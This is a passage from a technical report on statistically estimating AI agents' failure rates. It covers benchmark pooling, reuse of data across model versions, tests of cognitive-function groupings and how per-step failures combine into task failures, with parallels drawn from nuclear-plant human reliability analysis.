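Suppose an agent has 300 independent opportunities to fail and never does. Its failure rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If no failures occur in n opportunities, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Pooling ten benchmarks with 300 opportunities each and no failures gives a bound of about 0.1%. Reaching that bound on each benchmark separately would take 30,000 opportunities instead of 3,000, so pooling reduces the testing needed by 90%.

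This saving is real only if the results are exchangeable. Suppose the agent never fails on nine of the benchmarks but fails 0.5% of the time on the tenth. It still has a 22% chance of getting through 300 opportunities on the tenth without failing. The pooled bound of 0.1% would then be correct for the average failure rate across the ten benchmarks, which is 0.05%, but five times too low for the tenth. Evaluators also can't tell from ten records without failures that one benchmark differs from the rest. They therefore have the least evidence that pooling is justified when failures are rare, which is also when pooling is most tempting.

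### Separate, complete and partial pooling

When evaluators have some failures to compare, they can check whether pooling is justified instead of assuming it. Suppose an agent's failures of action execution come from three benchmarks. In one it types commands, in another it fills in web forms, and in the third it uses ordinary office software by clicking on positions on a screen.

| Benchmark | Failures | Separate estimate | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
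|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed commands | 8 of 400 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Web forms | 15 of 500 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Screen control | 36 of 300 | 12.0% | 4.9% | 11.3% |

Complete pooling gives 59 failures in 1,200 opportunities, or 4.9%, with a 95% interval of about 3.7% to 6.1%. None of the three measured rates falls inside that interval, so the pooled rate is precise but doesn't describe any of the benchmarks. If the evaluators had tested only typed commands and web forms, they would have pooled 23 failures in 900 opportunities and predicted a 2.6% failure rate for screen control, less than a quarter of the rate they later found.

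Partial pooling moves each benchmark's rate towards the shared average by an amount that depends on how much the benchmarks differ:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × shared average, where w = T / (T + S/n)

Here n is the number of items, in this case opportunities. S is the variance of a single result, which is p(1 − p) for a failure rate p. S/n is therefore the part of the variance that comes from chance. T is the variance of the true rates between benchmarks. If T is zero, every estimate equals the shared average, as in complete pooling. If T is very large, each benchmark keeps its own rate.

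The three observed rates (2%, 3% and 12%) have a variance of 30.3, of which chance would contribute about 1.5 on average. Subtracting that gives a rough estimate of 28.8 for T, or a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. With differences this large, partial pooling barely changes the three estimates. It would change the estimate for a small benchmark more. If the agent failed 2 times in 20 on a fourth benchmark, the separate estimate would be 10%, complete pooling would give 5.0%, and partial pooling would give 7.9%.

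The proposal needs something harder, which is the rate on a benchmark that nobody has run. With K benchmarks of n items each, the best available guess is their average, and the variance of its error is:

T + (T + S/n) / K

The second term is the uncertainty about the average, which shrinks as evaluators collect more data. The T at the front is the new benchmark's departure from the average, which data about other benchmarks cannot reduce. For the three benchmarks in the example, the formula gives these results using the average S/n.

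| Data available | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks, as tested | 38.9 | 6.2 points |
| Twice as many items in each | 38.7 | 6.2 points |
| Twice as many benchmarks | 33.9 | 5.8 points |
| Unlimited benchmarks | 28.8 | 5.4 points |
| Three benchmarks, with context factors that explain 90% of T | 4.4 | 2.1 points |

Recording a context factor such as "the agent must click on exact positions" could improve predictions for a new benchmark a lot, because they would then depend on whether it involves clicking. Doubling the testing on each existing benchmark barely improves these predictions.

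T is very hard to estimate from a few benchmarks. If true rates follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, the data above are compatible with a standard deviation from about 3 to 35 percentage points. Typed commands and web forms alone would have given an estimate of zero, because their rates differ by no more than chance would explain. An evaluator with only those two benchmarks would have had statistical support for complete pooling, but would have been badly wrong about screen control.

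Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this kind of mistake to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any set of observations fits many descriptions that imply different results for the next case. The results for typed commands and web forms fit "this agent executes actions reliably" and "this agent executes typed actions reliably" equally well. More results of the same kind would never show which description is correct. Reynolds recommends varying the features that might change the result, which here means testing an agent that has to click.

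Context factors can also explain too much. With three benchmarks, dozens of features distinguish screen control from the others, and any of them would account for its high rate. If evaluators add factors until each benchmark has its own context, the third premise becomes trivially true because no two sources share a context, and no failures can be pooled. Evaluators should keep a factor only if it improves predictions for a benchmark that wasn't used to choose it.

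### Partial pooling in AI evaluation

AI evaluators already use partial pooling, but for success on whole tasks, not for failures of single functions. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models, which group results by task and tasks by benchmark, and let each level borrow information from the others. It recommends these models particularly for small samples, including evaluations with fewer than 20 results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later used *HiBayES* as one of its tools in a comparison of four statistical methods. On an agent benchmark, it estimated how much extra reasoning helped, using both a hierarchical model and a resampling method that also accounted for the grouping. The hierarchical model's estimate was four times less sensitive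 to the amount of data.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) fitted a statistical model with tasks grouped by benchmark and partially pooled effects for the AI models. The benchmark affected success more than any other variable, while changing the agent's prompt or removing individual tools had no significant effect. Cybench was much harder than InterCode CTF, although both consist of hacking challenges. Adding a level for subject area above the benchmarks made the fit slightly worse. These results suggest that benchmarks under a shared heading may still differ widely, though a subject area is not a cognitive function and the comparison covered only two AI models.

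Ranking models is easier than predicting their failure rates. Hardy and colleagues separated the variance in nearly 30,000 agent runs into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 means no error. Running the full set of benchmarks cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of around 0.71. Adding unlimited tasks to a single benchmark while keeping the same few scaffolds would raise its reliability by at most 0.10.

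Rankings aren't subject to the floor at T because they reflect a model's average standing across benchmarks, and the peculiarities of individual benchmarks average out as evaluators add more benchmarks. Someone estimating the failure rate for one new job can't average out that job's peculiarities. A failure rate is also an absolute score, and Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

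### Matching records by context

In the NRC's alternative to estimating one rate and then adjusting it for context, an analyst searches SACADA for records that match the context of interest and counts the failures among them. Chang and colleagues demonstrated this on 7,042 datapoints, starting with the 1,990 in which the main function was deciding. A procedure guided the decision in 1,282 of these, the crew had also trained for the situation in 959, and the criteria were also clear in 861. After they matched workload, time pressure, communication and several minor factors, the 201 remaining datapoints, which came from 16 different tasks in nine scenarios, included no failures.

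The matching is easy to understand and requires no formula for how context factors combine, but it leaves few records for each context. No failures in 201 opportunities gives an upper bound of 1.5%, about twice the 0.86% failure rate for all 1,990 decisions, so the matched records can't show that this context is safer than average. Chang and colleagues then changed one factor, from decisions guided by a procedure to those based on the crew's own knowledge, and found one failure in 115. Even if the two contexts had identical failure rates, a single failure would fall in the smaller group 36% of the time. Chang and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration of the method.

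A later analysis shows that the groups are usually small. Nelson, Grantom and Quintanar-Gago (2018) started with 25,784 SACADA trials in *Methodology for Supporting the Determination of Human Error Probabilities*, but about half had no function label. The other 12,791 fell into 548 different contexts, or about 23 trials each. Since 12 to 15 crews typically performed each scenario, an average context covers only one or two scenarios and so pools very little. Leaving out the factors common to all functions, such as workload and time pressure, reduced the number of contexts to 172. The largest group for diagnosis and planning then grew from 315 trials to 1,590, but it no longer separated busy crews from quiet ones.

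One context in that analysis illustrates exchangeability. It had only 31 of the 5,485 trials but 8 of the 39 failures in diagnosis and planning, a failure rate of 26%, compared with 0.6% for the other contexts combined. But the 31 trials came from two scenarios, so nobody can tell whether the recorded factors caused the failures or something else about those scenarios did. An analyst who applied the 26% rate to a new task in the same context would be assuming that the recorded factors caused the failures.

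Matching records by the number of adverse factors instead of their exact combination gives larger groups, but failure rates did not rise steadily with that number when Chang and colleagues tried this for understanding. Crews failed 0.3% of the time with no adverse factors, 0.6% with one, 9.1% with two and 1.2% with three, and they never failed in 44 trials with four or five. The small numbers may explain part of this pattern. Chang and colleagues also suggest that some factors matter more than others and that crews may take more care when a task is obviously hard.

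Nelson and colleagues replaced matching with a Bayesian network for each function, which links context factors to types of error through conditional probabilities. The network can calculate an error probability for any combination of factors, but for combinations that are rare in the data, the result depends heavily on the network's assumptions. When a group has too little data, AI evaluators have a better remedy, since they can build more tasks in that context and run the agent on them. Context matching may therefore suit AI better than it suits reactor crews, provided that evaluators vary the tasks within each context instead of repeating one.

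### Pooling across model versions

The NRC pools data from studies that each sample many people, all of whom share a biology. A model version is more like a single test subject that evaluators can copy as often as they like, and its developer may replace it within weeks.

Versions also share training data, so their results aren't independent. If ten versions each pass the same 300 tests, an analyst can't count these as 3,000 independent opportunities to fail, because all ten may have learned from the same published solutions. Reynolds warns that a shared lineage can make evidence look independent when it isn't. The number of separate subjects in a database of AI failures may be closer to the number of developers than of versions.

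The simplest response is to discard the old results whenever a new version appears. This avoids bias but loses most of the data. Another response is to give the old results less weight by multiplying both the old failures and the old opportunities by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the old version failed 40 times in 1,000 opportunities, and the new one has failed once in 100.

| Weight on the old version | Failures | Opportunities | Estimated rate |
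|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1,100 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 21 | 600 | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |

Even at a weight of 0.1, the old version supplies half the opportunities. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers a statistical framework that lets evaluators reuse earlier evidence "when justified", but someone still has to decide when reuse is justified.

A less arbitrary method sets the weight from past changes. Suppose records from many earlier updates show that the failure rate typically shifts by 2 percentage points from one version to the next. This adds a variance of 4 to anything that the old version can say about the new one. At a failure rate near 4%, a single opportunity has a variance of 384, so the number of fresh opportunities worth as much as 1,000 old ones is:

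384 / (4 + 384/1,000) ≈ 88

No amount of old data is worth more than 384/4, or 96, fresh opportunities, because drift between versions limits its value, just as T does between benchmarks. When a new version is available and tests are easy to run, a hundred new tests can be more useful than the entire archive.

Analysts can also reuse question difficulties estimated from old data and measure only the new version's ability. Item-response models, which psychologists developed for exams, give each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and the chance of success depends on the gap between the two. NIST used a related statistical model to estimate question difficulties from the results of 22 language models. If the difficulties stay the same, a new version needs to answer only enough questions to estimate its ability.

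Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested a similar idea with whole benchmark scores. They predicted the scores of 27 models using only scores from models released earlier and a few fresh scores from each new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one fresh score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the prediction error because the fresh scores count as perfect predictions. They still conclude that a few fresh scores contribute more than additional old models. In a separate test, predictions for the newest models were better when the historical data came from more recent models. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, use stored answers from earlier models to reduce the number of questions a new model must answer.

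Reuse of this kind works worst for a model that is better than its predecessors. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods all relied on the new model resembling the old ones, and they were much less accurate for stronger models. For those models, few methods did better than averaging a model's results on a random sample of questions.

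In a function database, the equivalent approach would be to measure a new base rate for each function and keep the old weights for the context factors. That would save a lot of testing if a long document doubled the rate of missed lines for every version of the agent. But developers often work on such weaknesses. If an update made the agent as reliable with long documents as with short ones, the correct weight would fall from 2 to 1, and using the old weight would overestimate the failure rate for long documents by a factor of two. Catching this would take a few new tests with both short and long documents, so the safe plan that needs the least testing is to remeasure the base rates and spot-check the weights that matter most for the job.

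## Whether function groups predict performance on new tasks

Researchers can test a consequence of the third premise with ordinary benchmark scores. If detection is a real grouping for language models, a model's scores on some detection tasks should predict its scores on other detection tasks better than its scores on an arbitrary set of tasks do. A plausible list of functions doesn't guarantee this. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that how they built their list doesn't validate the dependencies they propose between abilities.

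A function group could pass this test and still have failure rates too different to pool. Suppose three models miss 1%, 2% and 4% of the relevant lines in software logs, and 10%, 20% and 40% in airline policies. Results on the logs predict the models' ranking on the policies perfectly, but a pooled rate would be too high for the logs and too low for the policies. Failing the test would be more informative. If every model had the same failure rate on both tasks, the rankings would match, so a failed test would show that the rates differ for at least some models.

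### Thirteen tasks in five groups

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from 23 families (a family is a series such as Llama or Qwen). Each model did text versions of 13 tasks from psychology laboratories, which fall into five groups by the research tradition they came from.

| Group | Tasks |
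|---|---|
| Working memory | Repeat digits; spot a letter that matches one shown two or three steps earlier; recall letters after judging equations |
| Cognitive control | Name a colour label and ignore a conflicting word; read a central arrow among conflicting ones; respond to one colour only |
| Episodic memory | Recall a word list; tell studied words from related ones; identify who said what in a story |
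| Social reasoning | Answer questions about a character with a false belief; follow beliefs about other people's beliefs |
| Metacognition | Rate confidence in an answer; bet on an answer |

Hou and colleagues left out one family at a time and predicted its score on each task from patterns in the other families. The baseline prediction used the first principal component of the family's scores on the other 12 tasks, which is the weighted sum that captures more of the variation between models than any other. They then added the family's average score on the remaining tasks in the same group, after removing whatever that component already explained. If the groups are real, this addition should improve the prediction.

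Using the psychologists' groups reduced the prediction error by 3.02%, but the interval runs from −5.85% to 6.01%, so the groups may not have reduced it. Adding almost any related tasks could also produce a small gain, so Hou and colleagues tested all 600,600 ways of sorting the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. Of these groupings, 14.62% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups. The psychologists' groups therefore did better than most arbitrary ones, but their advantage could still be due to luck.

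Two tasks from the same group were also no more closely correlated, on average, than two from different groups. The difference in average correlation was −0.021, with an interval from −0.085 to 0.066. Noisy scores don't explain this, because scores on every task except betting were highly repeatable.

To check whether their test could have detected real groups, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which correlations were about 0.16 higher between tasks in the same group than between tasks in different groups, the difference they estimated for people. In 97 of the 100 sets, no more than 5% of random groupings matched the intended one, so this comparison would very probably have detected groups this strong. The interval for the reduction in error was far less sensitive, excluding zero in only 26 sets. The 14.62% of random groupings that matched the intended one in the real scores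 is therefore better evidence for the negative result than the wide interval around the 3.02% reduction in error.

The human estimate is uncertain. It comes from 345 people who did five of the tasks, covering only two of the groups. The interval for the difference in group strength between these people and the models ran from −0.102 to 0.371, which includes zero, so the data don't establish that human scores group more strongly than the models' scores. In another sample, of 409 people and three tasks, the answer depended on how Hou and colleagues scored a test of false memories. The simulation shows that the method can detect groups of a certain strength, but people's scores may not have groups that strong either.

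Other ways of grouping the tasks did no better. Grouping them by the form of the answer, such as a confidence rating or a recalled sequence, reduced the error by 4.63%, and grouping them by correlations in the training families reduced it by 0.80%, but neither reduction was reliable. The correlation result is more informative because that grouping could include any groups found in the data.

### Why this doesn't refute pooling by function

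The groups are based on where the tasks came from, which may not match what the text versions require. In the word-list task, people have to remember the words, but the models still had the list in their input. They "recalled" 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people. Judged by what it requires, the text version is closer to finding information than to retaining it. Groups based on what each text version requires might predict performance better.

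The metacognition group was also weak. In the betting task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet, so for most models the score didn't show whether they knew when they were right. Yet it was the only other task that could help predict the confidence ratings. The 3.02% gain also depended on these two tasks and on one family of models.

Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and only nine of their models had 27 billion parameters or more. They measured scores on short tasks, but did not test agents or measure failure rates for single functions. They also state that the lack of a reliable advantage is not evidence that the groups are equivalent to random ones. Still, the result means that a shared label from psychology is not enough reason to assume the third premise for a set of tasks.

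The digit task shows that conditions can affect models and people differently. Asking for the digits in reverse order lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the models' by 42. With nine digits in forward order, the models scored 75% and people 33%, but with three digits in reverse order, the models scored 61% and people 96%. Both versions would belong under retention. Unless the records included the order, a pooled failure rate would be badly wrong for models, and weights taken from human experiments would not correct it.

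### One factor behind many scores

The summary number in *CogBattery* captured 39% of the variation between models and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of their parameter count. A second dimension explained barely more variation than it would in shuffled data. Studies of ordinary benchmarks have found an even stronger common factor using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that explain why some scores rise and fall together across models.

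*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early studies that disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. The factors correlated with each other, and comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one factor that affected every benchmark, and another that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

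More recent studies mostly support one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%, although up to three factors stood out from random noise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explained 90%, but the analysis covered only 19 models and five benchmarks. On a slightly different set of benchmarks in the same paper, scores for writing code had almost no correlation with scores on a hard test of general knowledge.

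A strong general factor leaves less variation for functions to explain. A bifactor model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes for benchmarks, makes this explicit by splitting the variation in scores into a general part and a part specific to each group. For functions, the split would be:

variation in a task's scores = general ability + function + the task's own peculiarities and noise

Suppose the function explains a fifth of the variation in scores that general ability doesn't explain. The table shows the typical error, in standard deviations, when an evaluator predicts a model's score from its exact general ability alone, and when the evaluator also knows its exact strength at the function.

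| Explained by general ability | Explained by function | Error knowing general ability | Error knowing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 12% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.28 |

As the general factor grows, the maximum reduction in error from the function falls from 0.08 to about 0.03. Real evaluators would gain less because they have to estimate both quantities from limited data.

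The general factor probably looks stronger in these studies than it would to someone choosing between leading agents, for two reasons. First, the samples can include both tiny and very large models, and larger models do better on nearly everything. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size, the share explained by their summary number fell from 39% to 27%. Second, benchmarks tend to mix several demands, so two benchmarks with different names may test some of the same abilities. Patel and colleagues deliberately wrote problems that mix demands.

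*AGC-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence for a more specific grouping. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' creativity scores across six domains. After fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) was statistically removed, one factor still explained 76.8%. The creativity tests therefore share something besides fluid reasoning, but this could be general ability that the reasoning measure missed. A stricter check would remove an overall score from many unrelated benchmarks and compare the creativity tests with arbitrary sets of the same number of tests.

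Factor studies can't settle the third premise, because they compare models with each other. They usually put every benchmark on a common scale first, which removes any difference in average difficulty between benchmarks. Pooling instead requires comparing one model's failure rates on different tasks.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

The best evidence for the third premise does compare tasks within one model. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, most of which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would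 need to answer it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

GPT-4o rated the questions, using written descriptions and three example questions for each level. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

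Their method shows why a pooled failure rate should be recorded with the difficulty of the questions. On about 3,800 questions that mainly demanded knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B was right 62% of the time. If the 699 hardest questions were repeated 500 times in the set, its accuracy would fall below 40%, even though its accuracy at each level of demand would stay the same. A failure rate recorded only under "knowledge of natural science" would therefore depend on which questions the benchmark's designers chose.

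Zhou and colleagues measured their predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They tested the predictions on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, and includes comparisons that Zhou and colleagues (2026) added for the *Nature* version of the paper.

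| Information used for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full text, read by a language model trained for this purpose | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Averaged numerical codes for the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| The 16 ability and knowledge ratings | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The three other ratings | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
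| One general difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Ratings based on six kinds of task | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Difficulty and the six kinds of task | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |

On familiar tasks, the trained language model predicted performance as well as the 19 ratings did. On new benchmarks, it predicted less well than the ratings, and the word codes did slightly worse than guessing. Descriptions of what a question demands therefore generalize to new material better than its wording does, which supports organizing test results by demand instead of by benchmark.

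### Ability type or difficulty?

Most of the predictive success on new benchmarks seems to come from general difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues measured by asking GPT-4o to rate how hard each question was from 1 to 5. That rating alone reached 0.699, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the result with all 19 ratings. On familiar tasks, it got only about two-thirds of the way. The detailed ratings thus helped least on new benchmarks, where a function database would depend on them most.

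The six kinds of task come from a classification by Miller and Tang and include summarising, reviewing work and retrieving information. On new benchmarks, ratings for these six kinds alone predicted little better than guessing, and adding them to the difficulty rating raised AUROC only from 0.699 to 0.711. The six kinds describe what people use a model for, so cognitive functions might predict better, but a function label without a difficulty rating would probably still predict poorly.

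Ability type could explain only the increase from 0.699 to 0.747, and that increase has other possible explanations. Some of it could come from the ratings for guessability, unusualness and length, since the result on new benchmarks falls to 0.731 without them. Nineteen ratings may also measure overall difficulty more precisely than one rating from 1 to 5. Six of the 19, chosen for their usefulness to the predictor, reached 0.742.

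A version of the random-grouping test could separate these explanations. Researchers could shuffle each question's 16 ability and knowledge ratings among the 16 scales and retrain the predictor. A question with one rating of 5 and fifteen of 1 would keep those ratings, but the 5 might move from logical reasoning to social cognition. The predictor could then still use a question's overall difficulty, but not which abilities or knowledge it requires. If the real ratings predicted performance better than many such shuffles, the advantage would have to come from the type of ability or knowledge required.

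The predictions are also too imprecise to estimate the rate of rare failures. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by 3.7 percentage points on average, and by 5.8 points for GPT-4o. An error that large is tolerable for a model that fails 30% of the time, but it is larger than the failure rate of an agent that fails 2% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues expect a wider range of questions to improve the predictions, because the 20 benchmarks cover the possible combinations of demands unevenly and contain few very hard questions. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the AUROC for predicting its success fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. These questions would probably be too easy for the best current models. They are also text-only, and few require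 the interaction that agent work involves.

Several later projects build on the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates the levels to estimates of how many people worldwide would answer correctly. This could make levels comparable across scales, so that a 4 for attention would be as hard for people as a 4 for reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what a model can do to what it tends to do.

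### A test on agent failures

None of these studies grouped labelled agent failures by function. *PACE* (2026) examines a related practical question, whether inexpensive test items that don't require tools can stand in for agent benchmarks. Its reasoning is that software repair needs planning, code generation and verification, which cheaper tests already measure. But even if these items predict success on agent benchmarks, they may do so only because stronger models do better on both kinds of test.

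This example shows how a test on failures would work, and how difficulty could make its result misleading. Suppose an agent has these failure rates on six kinds of work.

| Function | Kind of work | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find a line in a log | 5% |
| Detection | Find a clause in a policy | 6% |
| Detection | Notice a pop-up | 4% |
| Action execution | Type a command | 2% |
| Action execution | Fill in a web form | 3% |
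| Action execution | Click on an exact position | 12% |

An evaluator predicts each rate from the average of the other two in its group. With the two functions as groups, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 4.8 percentage points. Ignoring functions and averaging the other five rates gives a smaller error, 3.9 points. Of the ten ways to split six kinds of work into two groups of three, the split by function has the largest error, because clicking and typing are in the same group but have very different rates. The best split puts the three highest rates together and has an error of 3.4 points. That split only sorts the work by difficulty, and the evaluator could find it only by looking at the rates it was trying to predict.

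Six kinds of work are also too few for a convincing test. Even if the split by function had ranked first, a random split would have had a one-in-ten chance of doing the same. A better test would need many more kinds of work, perhaps 30 from a dozen benchmarks, with counts of failures and opportunities to fail for agents from several model families. The test could then proceed as follows.

1. Annotators assign each kind of work to a function and rate its difficulty and context factors without seeing any failure rates.
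2. Evaluators set aside one benchmark and one model family.
3. They predict the missing failure rates from the agent's overall ability and the ratings of difficulty and context. To estimate that ability, they use the agent's results on the other benchmarks.
4. They predict the same rates again, adding the agent's results for the same function on the other benchmarks.
5. They repeat the fourth step with thousands of random groupings in place of the functions, then go through the whole procedure with a different benchmark and family set aside.

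*Agent psychometrics* (2026) offers a starting point for the baseline in the third step. It predicts whether a coding agent will succeed at a given task by adding an ability estimate for the language model to one for its scaffold, which allows comparisons of agents across benchmarks. Function labels would be useful only if they improved on the predictions of such a baseline.

To make the comparison fair, each random grouping should have groups of the same sizes as the functions, with the same number of kinds of work from each benchmark. Otherwise the functions might predict better or worse than the random groups only because of which benchmarks their tasks come from. The groups should also have a similar spread of difficulty, because a function could predict well just by containing tasks that are equally hard. With 30 kinds of work in six groups of five, there are more than 100 quadrillion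 groupings before these constraints, so evaluators would have to try a random sample of perhaps 10,000.

Evaluators should also simulate the whole test before collecting the data, to check that it can detect function effects large enough to matter. If the simulated test often missed real groups, they would know to add benchmarks and kinds of work. Hou and colleagues ran their simulation only after seeing their results.

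Function groups would pass if fewer than 5% of the random groupings predicted as well. Evaluators would also have to report how far the predictions were from the true rates, because function groups could beat nearly all the random groupings and still be of little use. If function groups reduced the typical error from 3.9 points to 3.5, a hospital that needs an agent to miss fewer than 1% of drug allergies would still have to test the agent on its own patient notes.

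## From function failure rates to the failure rate of a whole task

Even with reliable failure rates for every function, a customer still needs to know how often the whole job will go wrong. The fourth premise is that evaluators can calculate this from the function rates. Suppose a task needs function 1 a total of n₁ times, with failure rate p₁, and so on for the other functions. If the failures are independent and any uncorrected failure sinks the task, the rule is:

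P(task fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

An agent that has to detect, understand, decide and execute once at each step might fail at these functions 1%, 3%, 2% and 1% of the time. The chance that a step fails is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 6.8%. The agent would fail about 76% of 20-step tasks. If it notices and corrects half of its failures, the failure rate falls to 3.4% per step and about 50% per task.

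The calculation can help a developer decide what to fix. Without recovery, eliminating every failure of understanding would cut the predicted task failure rate from 76% to 55%, while eliminating every failure of execution would cut it only to 70%. But these figures depend on a correct description of the task. Agents choose their own routes, so the number of steps may differ from the description. If the agent needs 30 steps, the predicted failure rate is 88%.

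### When failures cluster

The rule assumes that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. Suppose that one run in five is hard for the agent, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous. The agent fails at 26% of the steps in those runs and at 2% of the steps in the others. The average failure rate per step is still 6.8%, but the agent fails only 47% of its tasks, because many of the failed steps occur in runs that had already failed at an earlier step.

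| Assumption | 20-step tasks that fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, no recovery | 76% |
| One run in five is hard, no recovery | 47% |
| All failures fall in the same runs, no recovery | 6.8% |
| Independent failures, one check catches half | 50% |
| A second check catches half of what the first missed | 29% |
| A second check misses the same failures as the first | 50% |

An evaluator who knows only the average failure rate per step can't rule out any task failure rate from 6.8% to 100%. The last two rows matter most in practice because developers often add checks to make an agent safer, and a check that misses the same errors as the agent doesn't make it safer.

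Errors that cause other errors also distort the rates that go into the rule. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of misunderstanding the job at each step and, once it has, gets half of the later steps wrong. If it never corrects the misunderstanding, 33% of 20-step tasks fail. An evaluator who counts every error will find a rate of 10% per step, and the rule will predict that 88% of tasks fail. Evaluators can avoid this by calculating the rates only from steps that the agent reached without an uncorrected error. They can use the remaining steps to estimate how errors spread.

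### Why an agent's failures may cluster

Xing and colleagues describe three kinds of dependence between human failures. In consequential dependence, the outcome of one task directly affects another. At the Braidwood plant in 1990, an engineer told a worker to close a vent valve, but a second engineer, running a different test, had another valve opened before the worker finished. The reactor lost about 600 gallons of coolant. In resource-sharing dependence, two tasks draw on the same pump, water supply or staff.

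In cognitive dependence, one mental mechanism causes several failures, so gauges can agree and all be wrong because of the same oversight. In 1990, operators at the Catawba plant watched three gauges for a rise in pressure while they filled the cooling system. All three were still cut off from the system after maintenance, and the operators overpressurized it.

The NRC's method handles dependence by re-estimating the later action's error probability under the conditions the earlier failure created. This could suit agents, since evaluators can restore an agent to a point just after an error and measure its performance from there. The NRC's table on dependence contains accounts of events but no probabilities.

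An agent can carry a wrong belief through an entire run. In Shen and colleagues' reruns, the agent usually went wrong when it adopted a wrong diagnosis, before it made any bad edit. *TRAIL*'s annotators found nearly six errors per trace, which is consistent with errors leading to more errors, although long and difficult runs would also produce many independent ones.

An agent that checks its own work may repeat the reasoning that misled it. How often models correct a false claim also depends heavily on whether the claim appears to be their own thought or to come from elsewhere, as in the experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite. A recovery rate measured on errors that evaluators planted in a tool's output may therefore not apply to errors in the agent's own reasoning.

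Using several agents doesn't necessarily help. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* calls it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, and "conformity bias" when agents reinforce each other's errors. Early agreement was also a common problem in the debate traces described earlier. Suppose three copies of a model each misunderstand a document 3% of the time and take a majority vote. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong 0.26% of the time. If all three share half of their errors, it is wrong about 1.6% of the time, so the extra copies remove only about half of the errors instead of more than nine-tenths.

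### How often people recover

There is little evidence on recovery from errors, even for people. Xing and colleagues say recovery modelling is underdeveloped and summarise only a few studies. In one, by Massaiu and Holmgren, five American reactor crews made 65 errors during three difficult simulated emergencies.

| Function | Errors | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 2 | 40% |
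| Action execution | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Decisionmaking | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Understanding | 17 | 1 | 6% |

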